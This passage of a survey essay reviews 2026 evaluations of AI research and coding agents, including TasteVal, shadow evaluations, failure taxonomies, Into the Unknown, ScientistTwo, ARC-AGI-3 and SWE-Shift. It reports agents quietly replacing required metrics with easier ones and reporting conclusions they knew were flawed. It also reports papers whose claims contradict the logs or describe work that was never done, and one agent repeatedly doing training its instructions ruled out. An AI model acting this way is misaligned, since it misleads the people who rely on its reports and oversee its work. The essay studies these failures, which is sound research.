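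The directive also did not change the problem definition. The Researcher already had permission to write any training code, and the metric was Recall@6 both before and after. In System A, the team's "paradigm shift" was a move to a distant part of the same search space. In System B, the agent was apparently not allowed to switch to new embeddings, so it may have needed a person because of its permissions more than its ability.

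Srinivasan and Paragiri's fire experiment avoids the difference in models, because GPT-5.5 was both the agent and the outside judge. In one run, the agent tried to stop at a formula whose score was within noise of the starting model's, and the judge made it continue. In another, the judge sent the agent back to try new combinations, but the agent still kept the original formula in the end. The outside pressure there led to more searching but not a better result. The researchers had first added a paragraph to the agent's instructions asking it to borrow mechanisms from other fields. The agent then combined several mechanisms sooner, but its best results did not improve.

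*AdaEvolve* (2026) provides a controlled test. This system evolves programs in several separate populations and tracks recent progress in each with the signal

$$G_t = \rho\,G_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\delta_t^2,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the relative improvement at step $t$, or zero if there was none, and $\rho$ sets how slowly past progress fades. With $\rho = 0.9$, for example, ten steps without improvement reduce the signal to 35% of its value. When the signal is low in every population, a separate call to a language model reviews the problem, the evaluator and the recent failures, and suggests a different tactic.

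One task was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. In one run with GPT-5, the search reached 2.541 by step 7 and stalled. At step 15 the language model suggested adjusting the circles' positions with a standard numerical optimiser. The next program scored 2.610, and the run finished at 2.636, just above the best human result of 2.634.

The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time and ran each version three times. Without the suggested tactics, the average score fell from 2.629 to 2.521 on circle packing and from 0.718 to 0.548 on a signal-filtering task. These were the largest losses on both tasks, although limiting the system to two populations lowered the filtering score almost as much, to 0.551. Because the metric stayed fixed, this is good evidence that a well-timed suggestion helps a stalled search within an existing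 problem definition. A model made the suggestions, and nobody supervised the run.

A loop can sometimes escape a stall without new advice. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, all using GPT-5.4 and 100 experiments per run. Karpathy's autoresearch method improved the results by an average of 19.2% of the metric's full range, compared with 19.3% for the best of the six, a much more elaborate tree search. Autoresearch did best on tasks where small edits often helped, but poorly on tasks where they seldom did.

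The researchers therefore wrote a version that runs as autoresearch until the score has stopped rising for a set number of steps, then branches out from several of its best earlier programs. This version averaged 20.8% and was among the top two on both kinds of task. The overall advantage is small, but the change required only a counter and a record of past programs.

Agents can also change direction too readily. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes agents that abandon an approach after a few failures without learning why it failed, and others that keep studying a hopeless one. To address both problems, it has each agent review its recent experiments and write its own policy for when to change direction. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tended to persist, and never restarted a project even though their software allowed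 it.

### Good advice that agents did not use

In the telecom study, *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, also from September 2026, agents had to match reports of network faults with documents that resolve them. The metric was Recall@1, the share of queries for which the top result is correct. People at Nokia Bell Labs had designed an internal system that scored 0.380. It combined several models, used a language model to create extra training data, and re-ranked the first list of results.

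The researchers ran eight campaigns with agents based on Claude Sonnet 5, Cursor's Composer 2.5 and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B. Agents without guidance defaulted to tuning standard settings. No agent tried any of the three techniques behind the internal system, even though the documentation described them in some campaigns.

The agents' work was still useful. The best campaign reached 0.343 with a single model after 17 experiments, compared with 0.200 for a single human-trained model and 0.251 for an earlier ensemble. Running more didn't guarantee a better result, since a team of agents that ran 132 experiments reached only 0.265. Many choices seemed arbitrary. For instance, an agent raised the maximum document length from 256 to 384 tokens without checking how long the documents were.

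The agents may have had a practical reason to ignore the three techniques. The researchers formally defined the task as ranking documents by comparing embeddings from a single model, which excludes an ensemble or a second ranking step. If the starting code worked the same way, the agents would have had to restructure it to use these techniques, but could change the learning rate by editing one number. The researchers could have added the techniques to the agents' list of options, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of asking the agents to discover a system. They also caution that their campaigns differed in several ways at once, and that newer agents may behave differently.

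The timing of advice may matter too. The telecom agents ignored ideas in their background documents, and the agent for Amazon's System B tried 100-epoch training at least six times although its instructions ruled this out. Advice seems to have had more effect in System A and *AdaEvolve*, where it arrived during a stall and set the next task. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies gave the same advice at different times.

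### A stronger agent without a critic

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that an agent can manage its own search. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code. Twenty-four experts did the same job with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt was the standard for that task. Every run had 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU.

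They compare a model with the expert by the computing time each needs to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needs}}{\text{GPU hours the model needs}}.$$

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to reaching a score in about 17 hours that took the best expert 40. Its lead in final results was smaller. By the end of a run, it had improved on a simple starting solution 1.14 times as much as the expert had. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

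No Criticizer steered these runs. Automated monitors checked for unclear experiment descriptions and leaks of hidden test scores, but they gave no research advice. Newer models also stalled less often. Jaffe and Sherburn found that 43% of runs with Claude Fable 5.1 were still improving their test score after 30 hours, compared with 21% of runs with GPT-5. Older models such as o1 usually only tuned their first valid solution. Opus 4.6, the model behind Amazon's Criticizer, had a multiplier of only 0.40, so the Amazon results may understate what a current agent could do alone.

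In one variation, the agent acted as something like its own critic. Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often predicted results and listed conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

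The best experts were still better than Fable 5.1 at deciding which results to trust. They began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment or abandoned an idea partway through.

In all eight tasks, the model received a stated problem, a fixed scoring rule and a validation score for each solution it submitted. Only the final test score was hidden. The results therefore count against the claim that agents working on a fixed problem need outside help to leave an exhausted approach. Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure whether agents can choose or redefine a problem.

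A model sorted 540 of the agents' submitted solutions into four classes: tuned versions of a known method, combinations of known methods, methods with a modified component, and methods with a newly invented component. Tuning dominated in runs with a multiplier below 0.5, and combinations dominated above that. None of the agents' solutions contained an invented component, but neither did any of the experts', so a lack of invention doesn't distinguish the two groups under these conditions. Of the experts' solutions, 20% were tuned versions of a known method, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a component.

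In a further test on four of the tasks, the researchers told the models that a hidden score existed but withheld the scoring rule and the validation scores. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison favours the experts, who could see their scores. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the missing scores. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets selected as likely to resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the hidden score poorly.

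## How agents do research when no measure of success is given

When *TasteVal* withheld the scores, the models wrote their own tests. This was possible because a hidden score existed and the models had some idea from the task of what it measured. Many research questions have no score at all. In an open-ended task, the agent gets no feedback from the environment on whether it is getting closer, so it has to decide for itself what a good answer would be and when to stop.

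Several evaluations from the second half of 2026 tested agents with no given measure of success, or in similar conditions. The agents often changed the problem definition unprompted, mostly by replacing the original aim with one that was easier to reach.

### Questions from two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public and asked that paper's authors to review the result. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. They wanted to avoid relying on anonymous peer review, which is noisy. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

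One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, called for a detector that warns when the data fed to a tabular model have changed in character. The authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, further credit for GPUs, and access to the web. It could ask a separate copy of the model to review its drafts on a NeurIPS form and send them to three outside AI reviewing tools.

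The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper received a 2 and the tables paper a 1. Both reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments and found the writing very hard to follow.

The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators the team polled beforehand had expected errors that the agents could not resolve. The reviewers also thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

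The difficulties began after the first tests. The personas agent had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but after five hours it had seen some encouraging results from the first and dropped the other two. The tables agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments with artificial changes to the data. With well over a hundred hours left, it then argued that no such detector could exist. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

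The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses and rejected them on weak evidence, so they ended up with their least interesting ones. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and did not fundamentally change their approach after that.

Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed fatal objections next to trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

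Each review came with a verdict, so in a sense these agents did have a measure of success. But if the verdict remains "reject" after every small change, a loop can't use it to choose between changes. Repeated rejection is a reason to start again, but neither agent treated it that way.

### Why the agents didn't start again

Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, meaning they had no more ideas once their first ones failed. Others suspect epistemic lock-in, where the agents had committed to a conclusion and interpreted all later evidence in light of it.

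These explanations predict different results for a fresh copy of the agent. If the agent has run out of ideas, a copy with the same information should do no better. If it is locked in, a copy that has never seen the abandoned work should do better. The agents could launch such copies and regularly did so for other jobs, but they rarely used them to restart, so we can't tell from the logs which explanation is right.

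The task may have encouraged agents to write papers about negative results. Every run had to end in a paper, with no option to report that the attempt had failed, and a negative result was the easiest thing left to write about.

The evidence is also limited, since it comes from five runs on two questions, and two of those runs were pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected both the study's design and how they interpreted the logs.

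The harness, an open-source program called OpenClaw, had a bug that crashed the agent's session 14 times in the tables run and five times in the personas run. The agent lost some of its memory of the work in each crash. To check whether the harness caused the failure, the team repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

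Reviewer bias alone probably doesn't explain such low scores, because the AI reviewer also rejected every draft. But this is weak evidence, because both papers were poor and nobody knows whether the AI reviewer would have accepted a good one. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and the study did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

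### Failures across 800 runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) uses a much larger sample of 100 tasks, each based on a published paper from one of seven scientific fields. For each task, the agent received a summary of earlier work and the puzzle that work had left open, but no method and none of the paper's findings. It then had to plan a study, search the literature, run and analyse experiments, write a report and review it.

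Seventy of the 100 tasks were open-ended, and the other thirty had an explicit target, such as the best published result on a measurable quantity. Eight pairs of model and harness each attempted every task once, for 800 runs. Six pairs used Claude Code, with models including Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other two were GPT-5 mini in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI.

Experts read complete records of runs and sorted the failures they found into 45 patterns. An AI judge, which could open the agent's code, logs and data, then looked for these patterns in all 800 runs. It found 12,712 instances, or about 16 per run.

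In the most common pattern, which appeared in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a critical flaw during its own review and then reported its conclusion unrevised. One agent was forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems and noticed that its baseline was broken. A one-line change would have fixed the baseline, but the agent left it as it was and opened its abstract with the resulting false claim.

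In 68.1% of runs, the agent replaced the required metric with one it could meet. Nobody asked for this change to the problem definition, which resembles the tables agent's decision to argue that its detector was impossible. Only 7.9% of failures were engineering faults such as crashes, which agrees with what Kirgis and colleagues saw.

The percentages depend on the judge's accuracy. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About one in seven of the patterns it reported was wrong by the experts' standard. The experts had also used these 50 runs to refine the list of patterns, so agreement on new runs may be lower. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the judge's labels for failures of reflection and adaptability, which include the unrevised conclusions behind the 82.5% figure.

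The results also can't show that open-endedness causes these failures, because the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. Papers that explain a mechanism, reconcile conflicting findings or overturn a consensus all became open-ended tasks, while papers that improve or correct a method often had a computable target. If agents did worse on the open-ended set, the subject matter could be the reason, so Fei and colleagues never compare the two sets.

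Giving an agent a target does not reliably make it act on the flaws it finds. The 70 open-ended tasks account for 560 runs, but 660 runs had an unrevised conclusion, so at least 100 of the 240 runs with a target, or 42%, had one too.

Giving an agent a target also does not guarantee that it works on what matters. One task scored the agent on its average improvement over a reference across six physics problems. After four attempts the average was −2.03, almost entirely because one problem scored −12.1. The agent correctly identified this problem in its log as the dominant one. After one more unsuccessful try, it turned to a problem on which it already beat the reference and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79, which moved the average to −1.96. Halving the deficit on the worst problem would have raised the average by one point.

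### Hypotheses that never reach the record

A flaw that the agent has written down is fairly easy to deal with. The harness can search the agent's review for admitted flaws and reject the report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim. Fei and colleagues think such a rule could work in principle, but they did not test one.

Fei and colleagues consider another failure, which they call frame-lock, much harder to repair. The agent settles on a narrow set of hypotheses at the start and never considers any others. A check can find a contradiction between a report and the logs because both are on file, but it cannot find one with a hypothesis that the agent never wrote down. If an agent attributes falling crop yields to drought and records only rainfall and yield, its files may be consistent even though the cause is a fungus. They conclude that this part of the problem depends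 on the model, not the harness.

That conclusion applies to checks that only read the record. A critic that knows something about crops could suggest the fungus without finding it in the files, much as the second model in the Amazon study suggested a new way to represent books. Such a critic might share the agent's blind spots, especially if it runs on the same model, but that would reflect gaps in the critic's knowledge rather than a general limit on outside help.

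Fei and colleagues also attribute the failures to the models more broadly, because the same patterns appeared in all eight pairs. Their design doesn't establish this, because no model ran in more than one harness and none of the harnesses forced the agent to act on its own review. A fault common to all three harnesses would have produced the same result.

### When scientists write out the conditions for success

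If agents fail because nobody has told them what counts as success, a full description should help. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave an agent such a description in *Into the Unknown*, published in October. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and listed the conditions a successful paper on each would have to meet. For each study, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, the direction to pursue and all the conditions.

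About half of the tasks still had no single number to improve. In one, the agent had to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The agent had to work out which experiments to run, but it knew in advance what the scientist would require of the answer.

Nine agents each attempted every task, producing 135 papers. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before finishing. An AI judge then checked the work for integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper matched the logs, and for completeness, meaning whether the required files and records were there. It also checked whether the work met the scientist's own criteria for success.

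None of the 135 papers met all three sets of conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers met every condition in each set, with the number that met at least 90% of them in brackets.

| Agent | Integrity | Completeness | Scientist's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 (13) | 1 (8) | 0 (4) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 (9) | 0 (1) | 0 (3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 (9) | 0 (4) | 0 (3) |
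| Claude Fable 5 | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Four others, each | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The zeros partly result from the strict rule. GPT-6 Astra met 83.6% of the completeness and scientific success conditions combined. If a paper had 30 such conditions and the model had an independent 83.6% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them in only about one of 200 attempts. Many of the failures also concerned the required files or records, which were inadequate in 128 papers, while 83 papers missed the scientific targets.

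The integrity failures are more serious. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. All 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity test. Kirgis and colleagues, who used the same model, found no significant cheating in their runs. The results may differ largely because Kirgis and colleagues looked for deliberate misrepresentation, while Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch, including careless ones. The main agent in the shadow evaluations also had instructions to double-check its helpers, and it caught five invented or misreported results before they reached the final draft.

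Carelessness alone can produce a false claim. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had run, but copied the list of experiments from the first program. The second program therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Later reviews relied on this result.

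Newer models did better on integrity. The number of papers out of 15 that passed on integrity rose from zero for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 to four for Opus 5.5, and from six for GPT-5.6 Sol to 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's score warrants some caution because the model was also the judge.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent accepted weak evidence that its work was complete. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement and documented the shortfall instead of trying again. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, acknowledged that its method missed the efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on three new materials, then wrote the paper. In 21, the agent replaced the required work without permission, using fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective.

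Giving an agent more time does not seem to help. When Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent, the longer runs met no more of the conditions than the shorter ones.

The agents here knew exactly what the scientist wanted and still lowered the target, so a missing definition of success can't be the whole cause of the failures in the shadow evaluations. These results also refine the fourth premise of the argument, that current agents seldom change a problem definition well unprompted. Current agents often change the definition, but most of the recorded changes spared them work. The Amazon agent that extended its catalogue to cover more books remains an unusual example of a useful change.

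### A system that improved on 86 published methods

The strongest results on the other side come from Google. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that tries to beat the method in a published machine-learning paper. Its agents list the method's limitations, propose ways to overcome them, test these on part of the data, and run the best ones in full. They then remove components one at a time to see which ones matter, and write a paper.

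The system improved on the published method in 86 of 107 cases. The average gain was 25.2% and the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average.

Most of the judges were also AI systems. One of them, ScholarPeer, is part of the system that wrote the papers, which revises each paper until ScholarPeer gives it a high score or the revision budget runs out. ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of the finished papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in the writing, accepted 72.1% of them and 76.3% of the human-written NeurIPS papers that had supplied some of the problems.

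This second reviewer was the most lenient tool available in the shadow evaluations, and it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected. But it accepted none of the papers from seven earlier AI systems that Nam and colleagues compared with their own, so it can tell better papers from worse ones to some degree.

A second round of revision raised the acceptance rate only with the reviewer that the system was optimising for. On 49 papers, the rate rose from 79.6% to 93.9% with that reviewer, ScholarPeer, but fell from 73.5% to 69.4% with the Stanford reviewer. The fall amounts to two papers, so it may be chance.

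Nine human reviewers also compared 33 of the AI papers with accepted papers by people and rated the two groups equal overall. They slightly preferred the human papers on method and the AI papers on the breadth of their experiments. This comparison is Nam and colleagues' best evidence of quality, but it covers only problems on which the system had already succeeded, whereas Lee and colleagues counted every attempt.

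ScientistTwo contrasts sharply with the shadow evaluations, even though the budgets were similar and both used Claude Opus 4.8. The task and the harness were different, and ScientistTwo also used Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the problems for which Nam and colleagues analysed costs, it took two to three days and about $3,800 per paper.

Each of ScientistTwo's problems came with a method to beat and a way to measure whether the system had beaten it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an outside review of the system, notes that ScientistTwo's tasks include datasets and metrics that a program can run. The harness also has a critic at almost every stage that can send work back or discard it, so an agent can't just note a flaw and carry on, which the agents in the 800 runs usually did.

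There is some evidence that the critics matter. The paper matched the code in 38 of 49 cases without the step that compares the text with the code, and in all 49 with it. The final audit looked for the same kind of mismatch that this step was designed to remove, so the perfect score does not guarantee honesty in general. It does suggest that a harness can fix one of the failures that Fei and colleagues attribute to the models.

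Nobody has given ScientistTwo a question without a baseline, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found no public version that would let others try. It is therefore unclear how much of the system's success comes from its critics and how much from working on problems with measurable results. Nam and colleagues say it does not yet consistently match the papers that conferences select for special presentation, and they hope to move it beyond "local algorithmic refinements".

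Figures from OpenAI also show uneven performance. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own work. According to TechRadar's summary (Udinmwen, 2026), agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

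The high failure rate on inference software is unlikely to come from a missing measure of success, because tests and timings can usually show whether the software works. Some work is hard even with a clear measure. The 46% figure shows that agents can complete a good deal of research without supervision, but it covers tasks of a few hours, not projects of several days in which the agent must decide what to investigate. Some of OpenAI's other measures, such as lines of code changed and experiments run, record how much work the company does, not whether that work addressed the right question.

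### Inferring a hidden goal and choosing a new one

Agents have recently made their fastest progress on a test in which they aren't told the goal. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the objects do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. When the test appeared in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

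ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on an adapted one. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on the adapted one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these ARC Prize results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The harness makes a large difference because the games take many turns. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the same two changes tripled OpenAI's results in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was the company's leading model. Some of the earlier low scores were therefore due to limits on what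 the model could remember rather than on its ability to reason.

On the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything. In a separate setup that let it write code, it built a model of each game and extended the model when something new appeared. In one maze game, it began with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat, a program for moving patrols, and another program to compare its predictions with what it saw. The game came without instructions, so the agent had to discover these elements itself. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim about ontologies, since the agent kept adding terms to its description of a problem while solving it.

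The result does not extend to choosing goals, because the experiments rely on a goal that the designer has already fixed and that the game responds to. Suppose, as an idealised case, that a game could have any one of 1,024 goals and that each well-chosen experiment rules out half of those that remain. Ten experiments then identify the goal. A player who guesses wrongly fails to finish the level and can try another guess.

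Experiments can show how well a fire model predicts burned area or smoke, but they can't show which of the two it should predict, because there is no correct answer to discover. The choice depends on what the model's users need, and people with the same evidence may decide differently.

Many research tasks fall between these cases. The agent can try to infer a scientist's standard for good work, but it can test its guesses only by asking someone or showing them results. In the shadow evaluations, which were of this kind, the authors had a standard and the AI reviews gave the agents a fair idea of it, but the agents did not act on what they learned. *Into the Unknown* wrote the standard out, so the agents did not need to infer anything.

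None of the evaluations described here measured whether an agent can choose a worthwhile new goal. Kirgis and colleagues supplied the research question, Lee and colleagues the direction, Fei and colleagues the unresolved puzzle, and Nam and colleagues the method to beat. The agents had to decide how to pursue the aim they were given, and the recorded failures were cases where they did not stick to that aim. ARC Prize likewise describes the mechanics and goals of its games as "closed-ended", and is now considering how a future benchmark could measure open-ended innovation.

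## What happens when requirements change during the work

Controlled experiments on changing requirements have mostly used coding agents, which build or repair software, rather than research loops. But both read and edit code, run programs and build up a history of what they have tried, often with the same models and harnesses.

The results apply to research loops if agents struggle because of how they handle that history and their earlier code, but they apply less well if the low scores come from how the benchmarks grade the work. A coding benchmark usually fails a program that breaks even one requirement, whereas a loop can keep a flawed version and repair it in the next round. A loop can also rescore its stored versions, as in the latency example, and reject edits that lower the new score. This helps only if someone has added the new requirement to the evaluator and the evaluator still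 measures everything worth keeping.

### One saved state, two continuations

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that compares how the same agent performs with and without a change in requirements. An agent starts repairing a piece of software, and at one of nine points the test program saves its files, its conversation and the rest of its working state. The agent then resumes twice from that saved state. One run continues undisturbed, while the other receives an update and must meet the requirements that apply after it. Since both runs share the same past, nothing that happened before the update can explain a difference between them.

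The benchmark has 120 scenarios, ten in each of 12 families of change. In most families, the agent's surroundings change. For example, a colleague edits the same function, a server process restarts, or a tool starts expecting different commands. Other families reveal a hidden constraint, correct a mistake or revise the goal. In the last two, the software stays the same, but the evidence about it is out of date or belongs to a different session. Only some of these are strictly requirement changes. Every scenario has at least one solution that the agent can reach with its own tools.

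All 17 systems did worse after the change. The table shows five of them, with success rates in per cent.

| System | Undisturbed | After the change | Paired success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 24.8 | 20.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0 | 18.3 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 16.1 | 14.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.4 | 12.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 10.7 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

Paired success counts a case only if the agent succeeds in both runs, or if it had verifiably finished the task before the change arrived. Chance alone makes this figure lower than the ordinary success rate. Even if the change had no effect, an agent with an independent 67% chance of passing each run would pass both only 45% of the time. Chance also helped GPT-6 Astra in about 4% of cases, where it passed the changed run but failed the undisturbed one. The first two columns therefore measure the harm from the change better,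 although the changed runs also have to pass some extra checks.

No system achieved paired success in two families of scenarios, tool or session changes and stale evidence. Each family offered 1,530 chances, from ten scenarios, nine starting points and 17 systems. These scenarios require more than working code. After a tool or session change, the agent has to discover the new interface, use it and leave unrelated parts of the session alone. With stale evidence, it has to get a report on the current state of the software before it edits anything or accepts that the work is finished. In one stale-evidence case, GPT-5.6 Sol reconnected to the current source of evidence and fixed the code, but the run failed because it hadn't requested a new report first.

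A paired success score of zero doesn't prove that the change caused the failure, because an agent can't earn paired success if it fails the undisturbed run. Huang and colleagues describe two GPT-5.6 Sol cases from each of these families in detail, and the model also failed all four undisturbed runs. It had completed two of the same repairs undisturbed in other families, so it was able to fix those bugs. The special conditions of these scenarios or chance may have caused the failures.

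The 24 detailed cases, two per family, also show how strict the marking is. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 11 undisturbed runs and four changed ones. In five of the seven cases that it passed undisturbed but failed when changed, its code still passed the checks on the task itself, and the run failed for another reason. In one of these, the agent put a new dependency exactly where a reviewer had asked for it, but also added a test to a file outside the permitted scope.

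The strongest systems did worse when the change came late. GPT-6 Astra's paired success was 20 percentage points lower when the change came at the last three points in the work than at the first three, and Claude Fable 5.1's was 15 percentage points lower. Some weaker systems did slightly better with late changes, though their success rates were much lower to begin with. A late change leaves the agent with more finished work to revise and more conclusions to reconsider, but the conversation is also longer by then, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

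Running out of tokens does not fully explain the agents' difficulties. Each run could use a million tokens after the change. In a separate test with five systems, raising this limit to four million helped a little, but raising it further to 16 million added less than 0.3 points.

### Requirements that arrive in stages

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) found that agents did better when requirements arrived gradually. The study tested 12 models, all using Claude Code as the harness, on 61 tasks that add features to existing software. One task extends Excalidraw, a drawing program. The user first asks for a menu for creating connected shapes, then the connected shapes themselves, then connectors that follow a shape when someone drags it. Three more stages add shape conversion, blurring and clipping.

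The researchers ran each task in three ways. In the first, the agent received all the requirements at the start, and in the second, it received them in stages. In the third, the requirements also came in stages, but a simulated user reported faults, with up to two rounds of correction per stage. The final requirements and tests were the same in all three. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the finished program met every requirement and the original features still worked.

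| Model | Everything at the outset | In stages | In stages, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 54.1 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 63.9 |
| Hy3 | 21.3 | 32.8 | 36.1 |
| All 12 models | 40.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 |

All 12 models did better with stages than without, and better still with corrections. This doesn't mean that changing requirements help in themselves, because working in stages lets an agent concentrate on one request at a time. The test program also skips any request that the software already satisfies, so the agent can infer from each new request that something is missing. Corrections give it still more information, and they raised token use by 47%. These advantages outweighed the disadvantage of not knowing the whole plan.

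The changes were also mild, because the user only added requirements, so nothing the agent had been told earlier became wrong. However, 85 of the 147 groups of later requirements depended on information that the agent could not have had before. When such information arrived, agents got the new behaviour working on their first response in 77.3% of cases.

Agents were much worse at recovering from a failure. When a stage failed and the user reported the fault, agents got everything working within two revisions only 15.4% of the time. In 20.9% of the cases where an agent fixed the requirement it was working on, another requirement was still unmet. Poor testing was part of the problem. In 75.3% of the runs that ended in failure, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a convenient substitute, such as an internal function that the live program did not use.

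### What an agent inherits from its earlier work

A change in requirements can cause at least four problems. The agent may keep relying on a conclusion that the change has made false. The design it chose earlier may not accommodate the new requirement. A replaced instruction may still influence its work, and it may destroy work that is still valid.

Two other benchmarks help separate these mechanisms, because each withholds part of what an agent would normally inherit. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) had agents extend their own programs with no record of the earlier conversation. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) gave agents the full history of instructions but a fresh copy of the software. The table compares all four designs.

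| Study | Earlier conversation | Earlier code | Earlier requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Kept, except in one control | Kept | Some no longer apply |
| Feng and colleagues | Kept | Kept | All still apply |
| Orlanski and colleagues | Removed | Kept | All still apply |
| Wu and colleagues | Instructions only | Removed | Some replaced or cancelled |

### Conclusions that are out of date

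The two evidence families in *SWE-Shift* best isolate outdated or misattributed conclusions, because the software and the goal stay the same. But no system succeeded in both runs with stale evidence, so those scores can't show how much of the harm came from trusting old evidence.

In a control experiment with five systems, Huang and colleagues first told the agent that something had changed, then added a summary of the current state, and finally also deleted the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised paired success by 6.0 to 8.7 points. Deleting the conversation brought the largest single gain for four of the five systems. For MiniMax-M2.7, which started at 5.7%, the deletion added 5.5 points.

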